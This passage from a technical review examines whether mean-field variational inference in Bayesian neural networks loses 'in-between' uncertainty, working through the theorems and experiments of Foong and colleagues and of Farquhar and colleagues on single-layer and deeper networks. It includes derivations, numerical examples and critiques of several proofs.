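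The linear results may greatly overstate the harm that assuming independent weights does in a deep network. In linear regression the precision matrix is the same at every setting of the weights, so training cannot find a region where the weights are less correlated. In a deep network the curvature differs from one solution to another, so training may find such a region. Hinton and van Camp's defence of independent weights relied on this variation.

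A linear model on the raw inputs also cannot show whether mean-field inference loses in-between uncertainty. As Foong and colleagues point out, even its exact predictive variance, $x^{\mathsf T} \Sigma x$, is a convex function of the input, so it cannot rise in a gap between two groups of data and fall again on the far side. The variance of a model with radial basis functions can, and in the 21-bump example it did so even under the mean-field approximation. A bump centred inside the gap has little effect at the training points, so its weight keeps most of its prior variance whether or not the approximation includes correlations. Treating the weights as independent is therefore not enough by itself to remove in-between uncertainty. The shape of the features also matters, and ReLU units are not bump-shaped.

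## Why one hidden layer is not enough for mean-field uncertainty

A linear model with bump-shaped features can keep its in-between uncertainty even when its weights are independent, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer mostly loses it. Foong and colleagues proved a limit on the predictive variance of such a network that holds for every mean-field Gaussian over its weights. The mean-field family therefore fails the first of their two criteria whenever the exact posterior's uncertainty rises by a large amount in a gap that the theorem covers.

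### What the theorem covers

Write the network as

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi(a_i(x)) + b, \qquad a_i(x) = \sum_d u_{id}\, x_d + v_i, \qquad \psi(a) = \max(0, a)$$

with independent Gaussian distributions on all the weights and biases. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a third input $r$ on the straight segment between them. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \le \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)]$$

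if either of these conditions holds:

- the segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are;
- the segment runs parallel to one input axis $d$ and crosses the plane $x_d = 0$, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$. With two inputs, the first condition covers the segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the second covers the segment from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. Neither covers the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. When the endpoints are at different distances from the origin or plane, the bound applies only to points no farther away than the nearer endpoint. For example, with a single input and endpoints $p = -1$ and $q = 3$, the bound applies from $-1$ to $1$ but not from $1$ to $3$.

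Both conditions are special cases of a more general one. Along the line, each coordinate must either stay constant or change sign, and the ones that change sign must all do so at the same point. The segment from $(-1,-2,5)$ to $(1,2,5)$ therefore qualifies too.

### Output weights: a sum of convex functions

The proof separates the randomness in the first layer, $\theta_{\text{in}}$, from the randomness in the output weights. By the law of total variance,

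$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}]\big] + \mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}]\big]$$

The first term is the variance due to the output weights, averaged over draws of the first layer. For any one draw, the hidden units have definite values and the network is a linear model on those values. Because the output weights are independent, their variances simply add up:

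$$\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b]$$

The square of a ReLU unit is zero on one side of its kink and a parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is also convex, as is an average over $\theta_{\text{in}}$. The first term therefore cannot be high between two points where it is low. The square of a bell-shaped bump is not convex, so this argument does not apply to radial basis functions.

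If the output weights and bias were correlated, the formula would have these extra terms:

$$2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\, \psi(a_i)\, \psi(a_j) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, b)\, \psi(a_i)$$

Covariances between weights can be negative, so they can cancel variance at the data while leaving it in the gap between the data points. The table shows an example with $f(x) = b + w_1 \psi(x) + w_2 \psi(-x)$, data at −1 and 1, and a variance of 1 for each of $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It compares independent weights with weights that each have a correlation of −0.99 with the bias.

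| Input | Variance, independent weights | Variance, correlated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (data) | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 (data) | 2 | 0.02 |

With the correlations, each sampled function is shaped like a tent, with a random height in the middle and nearly fixed ends. An independent distribution can also reduce the variance at the data to 0.02, but only if the variance of $b$ is at most 0.02, which limits the variance in the middle to at most 0.02 as well.

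In an earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) saw the same contrast in trained networks. They used single values for the input weights and fitted the output weights in two ways, with a mean-field Gaussian and with exact Bayesian linear regression, which keeps all the correlations. On two clusters of one-dimensional data, only the network fitted with exact regression was more uncertain in the gap. They explain why with a network of two ReLU units, whose function has two kinks. The data barely constrain where in the gap the kinks lie, so a good posterior should vary their positions. But moving a kink also changes the function at the data unless other weights change to compensate, which cannot happen when the weights vary independently.

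### Input weights: half a bowl per neuron

The second term in the split is the variance due to the first layer, with the output weights at their means $\mu_{w_i}$. The hidden units are independent of one another, so

$$\mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}]\big] = \sum_i \mu_{w_i}^2\, \mathbb{V}[\psi(a_i(x))]$$

These variances need not be convex. For example, if only a unit's bias is uncertain, its variance is near zero where the unit is off, rises as the unit switches on, and then levels off.

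The proof therefore uses a weaker property. Let $\lambda$ be the position along a line that the theorem covers, with $\lambda = 0$ at the origin or at the plane. The variance of the unit's input $a_i$ is then a constant plus a multiple of $\lambda^2$, so it is the same at $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. (On other lines there is also a term proportional to $\lambda$, which breaks the symmetry.) If the mean of $a_i$ rises with $\lambda$, the unit is on more often at $\lambda = 1$ than at $\lambda = -1$, so more of the variance in its input reaches its output. Foong and colleagues prove that the variance of such a unit's output keeps growing as $\lambda$ increases from zero, and that at any positive $\lambda$ it is at least as large as at $-\lambda$. In their slides they call this shape half a bowl. If the mean of $a_i$ falls with $\lambda$, the shape is mirrored.

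If $p$ is at $\lambda = -1$, $q$ is at $\lambda = 1$, and $r$ is anywhere between them, the rising units have no more variance at $r$ than at $q$, and the falling units have no more at $r$ than at $p$. The convex term at $r$ is no larger than the greater of its values at $p$ and $q$. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

The bound cannot be made tighter, as an example with two hidden units shows. One unit is on to the right of −2 and the other is on to the left of 2. Each has an output weight of 1 and an uncertain bias with a small variance $s$, and all other variances are negligible. At −3 and at 3 only one unit is on, so the variance is about $s$. At 0 both are on, so it is about $2s$. A mean-field network with one hidden layer can therefore have some in-between uncertainty, but when both ends are equally certain, the variance between them can be at most twice the variance at either end,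 which makes the standard deviation at most 41 per cent higher.

The paper's appendix also states the theorem for output weights that depend in any way on the input weights. That version is false, and its proof wrongly treats each mean output weight as a constant. For a counterexample, take an output bias of 1 and two units, $\psi(u_1 x + v_1)$ with $u_1$ near 1 and $\psi(u_2 x + v_2)$ with $u_2$ near −1, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are small and random. If the output weights are $-1/(u_1 + v_1)$ and $-1/(v_2 - u_2)$, the output is zero at −1 and 1 for practically every draw, but at 0 it varies with $v_1$ and $v_2$. Correlations between a neuron's own input and output weights are therefore enough to produce in-between uncertainty. The counterexample does not affect the theorem for fully independent weights.

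### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is a popular alternative to mean-field Gaussians. It keeps a single value for each weight but switches hidden units off at random, in both training and prediction, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting outputs. Foong and colleagues prove a stricter limit for it. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the predictive variance is convex over the input space, so on any line segment it is at most the larger of its values at the two ends. The proof is the first half of the argument above, since the first layer is not random and the second term is zero. If dropout is also applied to the inputs, the variance need not be convex, but at the origin it still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

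### Fitting the variance directly

Variational inference might lose in-between uncertainty because of a poor optimiser or a badly chosen prior, rather than because of the mean-field family. To show the limit of the family itself, Foong and colleagues dropped the ELBO. They fitted a Gaussian process to two separated clusters in one dimension and recorded its predictive variance, which rises in the gap, at 40 points. They then trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units for 50,000 steps to reproduce that variance, using squared error as the loss.

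The network could not produce the large bump in variance. Its variance was too low near the middle of the gap and too high further out, a compromise that satisfied the bound. A dropout network trained in the same way had almost constant variance. The theorem guarantees that no setting of the mean-field network's means and variances could produce the bump, so the conclusion does not depend on a single failed optimisation.

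Tempering the posterior or minimising a different divergence would not help either, as Foong and colleagues point out. The theorem applies equally to other methods that commonly use independent Gaussians, including the diagonal Laplace approximation and expectation propagation.

### The exact posterior on two clusters

A limit on the variance is a defect only if the exact posterior variance exceeds it. The exact posterior variance of a linear model on the raw inputs would not. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the methods on a small regression problem with two inputs and two clusters of data, centred near $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The line between the clusters runs through the origin, so the theorem applies. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and they drew 250,000 samples from its posterior with HMC. They also computed the exact posterior of the corresponding infinite-width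 Gaussian process.

HMC and the infinite-width limit gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much more uncertain in the gap around the origin than at the clusters of data. Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data. HMC could in principle have failed to converge, and a network with 50 units is not infinitely wide, but these unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce the same curve. The prior and likelihood were the same throughout, so the approximation must have removed the uncertainty in the gap.

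Foong and colleagues' workshop paper makes a similar comparison with 50 tanh units, which the theorem does not cover. Mean-field error bars were again about as wide in the gap as at the data. Variational inference with a full covariance widened them in the gap, though it was slightly too uncertain at the data. This suggests that the failure is not limited to ReLU units, and that the independence assumption causes it rather than variational inference in general. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) repeats the two-cluster test with a method that defines its approximation over functions rather than weights, and finds higher uncertainty in the gap.

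### Gaps away from the origin

Farquhar and colleagues correctly object that the theorem covers only special segments, so shifting or rotating the inputs can move a gap to where the theorem doesn't apply. One neuron is enough to show this. Suppose there is one input $x$, with data clusters at 1 and 8, and the neuron has an input weight with mean −1 and a small variance $s$, a bias of 6 and an output weight of 1. The neuron is active for $x < 6$, where its variance is $s x^2$. The predictive variance is $s$ at the first cluster, $16s$ at $x = 4$ and almost zero at the second cluster. If the first cluster is close enough to zero, a mean-field network's uncertainty can be arbitrarily larger in this gap than at the data.

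With a single input, the usual practice of centring the inputs on zero removes most of this freedom. If the variance is low at data points −2 and 2, the theorem limits it everywhere between them, including in a gap from 0.5 to 1.5. The exceptions are gaps on the side where the data extend further from zero.

With several inputs, a typical line segment between two clusters of data does not pass through the origin or run parallel to an axis. Foong and colleagues tested such segments by placing pairs of clusters at random positions in five dimensions. The infinite-width Gaussian process was more uncertain between the clusters, whereas mean-field and dropout networks with one hidden layer were often more confident there than at the data. For dropout, this follows from the convexity theorem, but for mean-field it is only an observation about networks trained in one particular way. A NeurIPS reviewer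 of the paper pointed out that a bad uncertainty plot does not show that a method can never do well.

### Gaps in high-dimensional data

Farquhar and colleagues also argue that the theorem becomes weaker as the number of inputs grows. Applying it repeatedly bounds the variance at any point in a box centred on the origin by the sum of the variances at the corners. A square has four corners and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024, so in ten dimensions the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners without violating the bound. The bound is this loose for points in the box generally, but on a diagonal between opposite corners the original two-term bound holds in any number of dimensions.

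A more serious difficulty is that new inputs in high dimensions seldom lie between training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains all of it. If so, the theorem does not apply to most inputs to an image classifier, though mean-field uncertainty could still be inaccurate for them.

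Foong and colleagues accept that their result matters most for low-dimensional regression, such as modelling measurements over space and time or tuning hyperparameters. But data with many inputs can still be close to low-dimensional. One real dataset in their paper has 14 inputs but varies mostly along a single direction, so many of its points lie roughly between others. Their slides show how too little uncertainty between data points can hinder a toy search for the optimum of an unknown function, where each new evaluation goes to the point with the best combination of predicted value and uncertainty. The Gaussian process found the optimum in three steps, but the mean-field network with one hidden layer had not found it after 15. Foong and colleagues describe in-between uncertainty as a good sanity check that "isn't everything".

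For classification, the theorem limits the variance of the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it does not cover the variance of the decision, which depends on which logit is largest. Even when the logits have little variance, the network's prediction can still be uncertain if their means are close together.

### Networks with more layers

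Few networks in practical use have only one hidden layer. Farquhar and colleagues agree that mean-field can be a problem in small and single-layer models, and defend it only for deeper ones, where the theorem does not apply. Foong and colleagues reply that researchers very often use regression with one hidden layer as a benchmark for inference methods. They also prove that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous variance function, and when they repeated the direct-fitting experiment with a second hidden layer, the mean-field network matched the target variance. The overconfidence they found in deeper networks therefore needs a different explanation. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper included a request to tone down their claims about single-layer and deep models, since their experiments used only small, low-dimensional datasets.

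## The case that depth can replace correlations between weights

Farquhar and colleagues argue that, because only the predictions matter to users, a rich predictive distribution can come from either a simple function with a complicated distribution over its weights or a complicated function with a simple distribution over its weights. They suggest adding layers rather than correlations, because standard software makes layers easy to build and efficient to run. Their research group at Oxford, OATML, concluded in the blog post *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?* that "the bigger your model, the easier it becomes to be approximately Bayesian".

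In his thesis, Farquhar splits MacKay's objection to diagonal covariances into three questions: whether the posterior of a deep network has strong correlations, whether good mean-field approximations exist even if it does, and whether inference methods find them. He also points out that an ordinary network, with one value per weight, is arguably the most extreme mean-field approximation, and such networks often work very well.

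One NeurIPS reviewer of Farquhar and colleagues' paper doubted that researchers believed mean-field was too restrictive, since most recent papers had reported good results with it. Another thought that much of the field had already moved on from mean-field because it was hard to train. After reading the other reviews, the first reviewer accepted that it was common to believe mean-field was too restrictive.

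### Two hypotheses

Farquhar and colleagues put forward two claims about what mean-field networks can represent:

- The Weight Distribution Hypothesis: for any Bayesian neural network with a full-covariance distribution over its weights, there is a deeper network with a mean-field distribution that gives a "similar" predictive distribution.
- The True Posterior Hypothesis: for any sufficiently deep and wide network, and any posterior predictive distribution, there is a mean-field distribution over that network's weights that reproduces it with arbitrarily small error.

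The Weight Distribution Hypothesis compares two approximations in networks of different depth. If true, it would let a modeller use a deeper network instead of modelling covariances between weights, but it does not imply that either approximation is accurate. The True Posterior Hypothesis compares a mean-field network directly with the exact predictions. Both hypotheses are claims that a suitable distribution exists, so under Foong and colleagues' criteria they concern the approximating family, not the method that selects a distribution from it.

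### Multiplying independent matrices

The evidence for the Weight Distribution Hypothesis begins with networks that have no activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, which is equivalent to multiplying it once by the product of those matrices. Farquhar and colleagues call this product the product matrix, $M$. The network computes $y = Mx$, as a one-layer linear model would, so the distribution of $M$ determines the distribution over functions.

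Take two 2-by-2 matrices whose eight entries are all independent:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e & f \\ g & h \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} ae+bg & af+bh \\ ce+dg & cf+dh \end{pmatrix}$$

The two entries in the top row both contain $a$ and $b$, so they vary together. Their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{11}, m_{12}) = \mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb{E}[e]\,\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathrm{Var}(b)\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[h]$$

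Entries in the same column likewise share weights from the right-hand matrix. But $m_{11} = ae+bg$ and $m_{22} = cf+dh$ share no weights, so they are independent. With two matrices, entries that differ in both row and column are always uncorrelated.

A third matrix changes this. Let $M = ABC$, again with independent entries, so that

$$m_{rs} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ri}\, B_{ij}\, C_{js}$$

The entry $m_{11}$ uses the first row of $A$ and the first column of $C$, and $m_{22}$ uses the second row and the second column. Both use every entry of $B$. Their covariance is therefore

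$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{11}, m_{22}) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Var}(B_{ij})\, \mathbb{E}[A_{1i}]\,\mathbb{E}[A_{2i}]\,\mathbb{E}[C_{j1}]\,\mathbb{E}[C_{j2}]$$

If every weight has mean 1 and variance 0.1, each of the four terms is 0.1, so the covariance is 0.4. The variance of each entry is 2.12, so the correlation is 0.19. The same calculation gives the following correlations for other depths.

| Number of 2-by-2 weight matrices | Entries in the same row or column | Entries sharing neither |
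| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result for matrices of any size and any independent weight distributions with finite means and variances. With three or more matrices, every pair of entries in the product can be correlated. If all the means are positive, every term in the covariance is positive, so the terms cannot cancel, and this remains true with each additional matrix. Three weight matrices correspond to two hidden layers, so the minimum depth is the same as in the existence theorems for non-linear networks.

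They say the covariance is usually non-zero and report that they never found a zero in their simulations. But the formula for the covariance between $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$ contains the means of the outer weights, so the covariance is zero if those means are. If all the weights have mean zero, as they do under the usual prior, no two entries of the product are correlated, though they are still dependent. Depth therefore creates correlations only to the extent that training moves the means away from zero.

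### Fixed outer matrices and the Kronecker-factored Gaussian

A Kronecker-factored Gaussian, one of the standard structured covariances, turns out to be a special case of three independent matrices. Fix $A$ and $C$ and let the entries of $B$ be independent Gaussians with variance 1. Let $\mathrm{vec}$ stand for stacking the columns of a matrix into one long vector. A standard identity then gives

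$$\mathrm{vec}(ABC) = (C^{\mathsf T} \otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(B)$$

The vector on the right is Gaussian with the identity matrix as its covariance, so the product is Gaussian too, with covariance

$$(C^{\mathsf T} \otimes A)(C^{\mathsf T} \otimes A)^{\mathsf T} = (C^{\mathsf T} C) \otimes (A A^{\mathsf T}) = V \otimes U$$

This is the Kronecker-factored form. Any covariance matrix $V$ can be factorised as $C^{\mathsf T} C$ and any $U$ as $A A^{\mathsf T}$, and the means of $B$ are free to give $M$ whatever mean is wanted. For example, let

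$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = A^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U = V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $m_{11}$ is $B_{11}$, and $m_{22}$ is $0.36 B_{11} + 0.48 B_{12} + 0.48 B_{21} + 0.64 B_{22}$. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

So for any deep linear network with Kronecker-factored layers, there is a deeper mean-field network that makes the same predictions. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a lower bound on what the product can express, since random $A$ and $C$ would allow much more. They do not suggest building networks this way. A mean-field Gaussian can't fix a weight completely, but it can approach the construction by making the variances in $A$ and $C$ very small.

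For a linear model with a single output, two matrices are enough to reproduce any full-covariance Gaussian. The first matrix rotates the inputs onto the principal axes of the posterior, where the weights are uncorrelated, so the output weights can be independent. In the earlier two-weight regression, all the data lay on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and ordinary mean-field was too uncertain along that line and far too confident across it. A first layer that computes $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, followed by independent output weights with variances 1/21 and 1, gives the exact predictive variance at every input.

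If the first layer is a precise rotation, its divergence from an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is the same for every rotation. Among such first layers, the ELBO is highest for the one that lines up with the posterior, 0.88 higher than with no rotation. Hinton and van Camp expected learning to behave this way.

### How much of full covariance is out of reach

With many outputs, depth cannot reproduce every full covariance. A full-covariance Gaussian over a 100-by-100 layer has 50,015,000 parameters, counting the means. Three mean-field matrices of that size have 60,000, so they can produce only a tiny part of the possible covariances. Matching the number of parameters would take about 2,500 matrices, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any number of linear layers could produce every covariance. This limit does not matter much if the layers can produce the covariances a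 task needs, but their theorem doesn't address whether they can.

The product is also not Gaussian, except in special cases like the one with fixed outer matrices. According to Farquhar, the products of most Gaussian matrices in simulations were "not remotely Gaussian", although products of up to seven matrices with a standard deviation of 0.23 per weight were close to Gaussian. For the same reason, adding layers generally changes the prior over functions, and therefore the exact posterior. Farquhar accepts that the shallow and deep networks have different true posteriors and proposes that both are good enough once the networks are deep.

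One reviewer of Farquhar and colleagues' paper objected that it replaces a computationally demanding covariance with a larger network, which may take as much computation to run and as much effort to design. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that three mean-field layers of width $K$ take time proportional to $3K^2$, while one Kronecker-factored layer takes time proportional to $K^3$, so the mean-field layers look faster when layers are wide. But they need more storage, with 60,000 numbers against 20,100 at a width of 100. The reviewer also noted that the paper gives no procedure for finding the deep network that matches a given covariance, and the published version still gives none.

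### Local product matrices

Activation functions seem to rule out multiplying the matrices together, but ReLU networks are linear in pieces. For one setting of the weights and one input $x^*$, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its value through, or off. We can record these states in diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Leaving out the biases, the output of a network with two hidden layers is then

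$$f(x^*) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x^*$$

Farquhar and colleagues call the matrix in front of $x^*$ the local product matrix. It changes with each draw of the weights, so it has a distribution, which they can estimate by sampling. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope, say 0.1, instead of setting them to zero, so the diagonal matrices contain 0.1 in place of 0.

They state that with three or more weight matrices, every pair of entries in the local product matrix can be correlated, as in the linear case. The result requires activations whose slope is never zero, so it applies to networks with leaky ReLUs but not ReLUs. If enough ReLU units switch off together, they can disconnect parts of the network and leave it effectively shallower than three layers.

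In the version that Farquhar and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, the proof seems to have relied on the remark that this was very unlikely in a trained network. A reviewer called that "not a convincing argument" and asked for a proper proof or a weaker claim. The meta-review asked them to check the theorems' rigour and rename them "propositions", the name used in the published paper.

The published proof has a gap because it treats the on-off pattern as a constant, although the pattern depends on the same random weights. A simple alternative proof fixes this and also covers plain ReLUs. For any non-zero input, we can choose means that switch every unit on and variances so small that a unit almost never switches off. The network then behaves like a linear one at that input, so the linear result applies. Such a proof shows only that correlations are possible, so we still need to check whether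 they occur in trained networks.

Farquhar and colleagues trained mean-field networks with 16 units per layer on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and estimated the covariances from 10,000 draws of the weights. A single layer had a diagonal covariance, as mean-field requires. The product matrices of deeper linear networks had both positive and negative covariances off the diagonal, and leaky ReLU networks had a similar pattern with extra correlations from units that switch on and off together. In a three-layer leaky ReLU network, 12 of the 20 entries they examined in the local product matrix had distributions with more than one peak, although every weight was Gaussian, while none did without the activation functions.

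In a further check on FashionMNIST test images, an average of 48.5 per cent of the units were on. With 100 networks sampled for each of 10,000 images, a whole layer was off in only four cases, and never more than one layer at a time. So the exception for plain ReLUs looks unimportant in practice, at least on this dataset.

A control experiment used five 16-by-16 matrices with entries sampled at random, with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.3, and found no clear structure in the covariance of their product. The formula predicts this, because with means so close to zero the true correlations are about 0.001 or less. The pattern in the trained networks therefore comes from training and not from depth alone.

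A reviewer of Farquhar and colleagues' paper asked them to distinguish the claim that depth induces correlations, which the field already knew, from the claim that mean-field inference in a deep network induces good correlations. The FashionMNIST plots support only the first claim, since there is no exact posterior to compare them with. Another reviewer suggested simulating data from networks whose weights have a known correlation structure and measuring how much of it a deeper mean-field network recovers. The published paper does not include this test.

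The local product matrix is also less informative than the product matrix of a linear network. In a linear network the same matrix applies to every input, so its covariance determines the predictive variance everywhere. In a ReLU network each input has its own local product matrix. Any finite number of sampled functions are all linear in some region around $x^*$, but the proof does not rule out that this region shrinks to zero size as the number of draws grows. So correlations in the matrix at one training point give little information about the variance in a gap some distance away.

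### One unit for the mean, another for the variance

The proofs of the existence theorems for two hidden layers use the universal approximation theorem instead of product matrices. This theorem guarantees that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough units.

Foong and colleagues use it to prove their Theorem 3. Let $g$ be any continuous function and $h$ any continuous non-negative function. Then a mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers can have a predictive mean arbitrarily close to $g(x)$ and a predictive variance arbitrarily close to $h(x)$ everywhere in a closed and bounded region.

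The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer, with inputs $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$f(x) = s_1\, \psi(a_1(x)) + s_2\, \psi(a_2(x)) + t$$

All the weights below these two units have tiny variances, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ are nearly fixed functions of the input. By the universal approximation theorem, they can be close to any continuous functions. Choose

$$a_1(x) \approx g(x) - \min g, \qquad a_2(x) \approx \sqrt{h(x)}$$

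so that neither is negative and the ReLU leaves them almost unchanged. Give $s_1$ a mean of 1 and almost no variance, give $t$ a mean of $\min g$ and almost no variance, and give $s_2$ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first unit and the bias then supply the mean, $g(x)$. The second unit adds nothing to the mean but contributes a variance of $a_2(x)^2 \approx h(x)$.

A small example shows what the extra layer adds. Suppose that we want a standard deviation of 0.1 at two data points, −1 and 1, and a standard deviation of 1 halfway between them. With one hidden layer, the variance in the middle can be at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, however many units there are. With two hidden layers, three units in the first are enough to build a tent:

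$$a_2(x) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\big[\psi(x+1) - 2\psi(x) + \psi(x-1)\big]$$

This equals 1 at 0 and 0.1 at both −1 and 1. Multiplying it by an output weight with variance 1 gives a variance of 1 at 0 and 0.01 at both −1 and 1. The variance is still a sum of squares with no covariance terms, but the squared functions no longer have to be single ReLUs. They can therefore be bump-shaped, like the radial basis functions that let a linear model keep its in-between uncertainty.

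The theorem extends to deeper networks, and Foong and colleagues also prove it for Monte Carlo dropout, provided the inputs are never dropped. If inputs can be dropped, the theorem fails at any depth. For example, a network with one input loses that input with some fixed probability and then gives the same output everywhere, so it cannot predict very different values at two points with low uncertainty at both.

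### Matching the whole distribution of an output

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still be quite different, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general statement, Proposition 4, about the whole distribution of the output. It supports the True Posterior Hypothesis for networks with two hidden layers.

The construction makes the first hidden layer produce a random number. With $D$ inputs, the layer needs $D+1$ units. One unit has input weights near zero and a bias with mean 0 and variance 1, so its value $z$ is a new sample from a standard Gaussian each time the weights are drawn. The other $D$ units pass on the inputs with a small error, which shrinks as the variances of their weights decrease.

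The rest of the network turns $z$ into a draw from the target distribution. Write $F_x$ for the cumulative distribution function of the output at input $x$, so that $F_x(y)$ is the probability of a value below $y$, and $\Phi$ for the same function of a standard Gaussian. Then $\Phi(z)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and

$$y = F_x^{-1}\big(\Phi(z)\big)$$

has exactly the target distribution. This is a continuous function of $x$ and $z$, so a wide enough second hidden layer can approximate it. If the exact prediction has two narrow peaks, near −1 and 1, the network only has to learn a steep step from −1 to 1 as $z$ passes zero. A single Gaussian over the weights, with one peak and no correlations, thus gives a prediction with two peaks.

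The proposition assumes that the target density is continuous, finite and nowhere zero. The proof also inverts the activation function, which is impossible for a ReLU that is off, but a large positive bias keeps the units on. The last step has a more serious problem. It infers that the densities are close because the cumulative distributions are, but a small, rapid ripple in a cumulative distribution makes a large difference to its slope, which is the density. The textbook theorem that the proof cites assumes that the slopes converge, so it can't be used to show that they do. A version of universal approximation that also matches derivatives would probably repair the proof for smooth activations. Without that repair, the argument still supports a claim about the probability that the output falls in any given interval, which is all that most users need.

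The construction shows less about mean-field inference than it first seems to, because almost every weight in it has a variance close to zero and one bias supplies nearly all the randomness. Farquhar acknowledges in the thesis that the argument requires only one noise variable and a deterministic network that takes it as an extra input. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) uses this idea to propose putting distributions on only some of the weights instead of all of them. It proves that several simple networks of this kind can approximate any conditional distribution under mild conditions, even if the random biases are never trained. It also warns that a finite-width layer in which every weight is random can destroy information about the input.

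On that reading, Proposition 4 shows what a deterministic network with a little added noise can represent. The result still supports the mean-field family, which contains such networks as a limit. But it gives no reason to think that a network with appreciable variance on every weight, which mean-field training often produces, can represent the same predictions.

### From existence to training

Both theorems may need extremely wide layers, and neither specifies how wide. Farquhar and colleagues add that the small variances are likely to make the ELBO very low. Under a standard normal prior, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds at least 4.1 nats to the divergence (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). With ten inputs and 1,000 units in the second hidden layer, the construction has about 13,000 such weights, which together add about 54,000 nats. With 1,000 observations, better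 predictions would have to gain 54 nats per observation to offset this, but raising the probability of a correct class from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty gains only about 7. Any network that fits its data incurs some of this divergence, but the divergence term clearly favors larger variances.

The same penalty arises in the rotated linear model. Fixing its four first-layer weights to within 0.01 carries a penalty of at least 16 nats, while aligning them with the posterior gains 0.88 nats. The aligned rotation is the best precise first layer, but training can also produce an imprecise one.

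Farquhar and colleagues name two more obstacles. It may be hard to choose a prior over weights that corresponds to the desired prior over functions, and the distribution with the highest ELBO in weight space need not be the best one in function space. In its post, OATML therefore tells readers not to take the theorem as evidence that variational inference will find such a network, and points to experiments for that evidence. A reviewer of Foong and colleagues' paper made the same point about Theorem 3, calling it "a result about models, not inference".

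The theorems also treat one input at a time. In the construction for Theorem 3, each sampled function is approximately $g(x) + s_2\sqrt{h(x)}$, with a single random number $s_2$ for all inputs. If a sampled function lies above the mean in one gap, it lies above the mean in every other gap. Suppose the outputs in two distant gaps each have a variance of 1 and are independent under the exact posterior. Their average then has a variance of 0.5, but this network gives it a variance of 1. Foong and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover covariances between outputs at different inputs. The limit seems to come from the construction rather than the mean-field family, because a first layer with many noise units, each multiplied by its own function of the input, could produce a wide range of such covariances.

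Farquhar and colleagues give one example of a trained network that gains in-between uncertainty from depth. They took 1,500 points from a sine curve, half with inputs between −2 and −1.4 and half between 1 and 1.8, and trained mean-field networks with 100 leaky ReLU units per layer. The uncertainty in the gap hardly rose with one hidden layer but rose visibly with three, though less than under HMC. For the three-layer network, they tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and chose 65, which on the usual convention widens the posterior a great deal.

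They present this as proof that a deep mean-field network can have in-between uncertainty, and one run is enough to show that. One reviewer of Farquhar and colleagues' paper wrote that there was far too little uncertainty to show that depth solves the problem. Another estimated from a plot in the authors' reply that HMC had two to three times the variance, and suggested that deep mean-field networks succeed because of the network itself, while the mean-field approximation merely does no harm.

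The existence theorems cannot settle that disagreement. To settle it, Farquhar and colleagues rely on HMC samples from small networks and on image benchmarks, where they found little difference between diagonal and structured covariances.

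## Which solutions the variational objective selects in deep and wide networks

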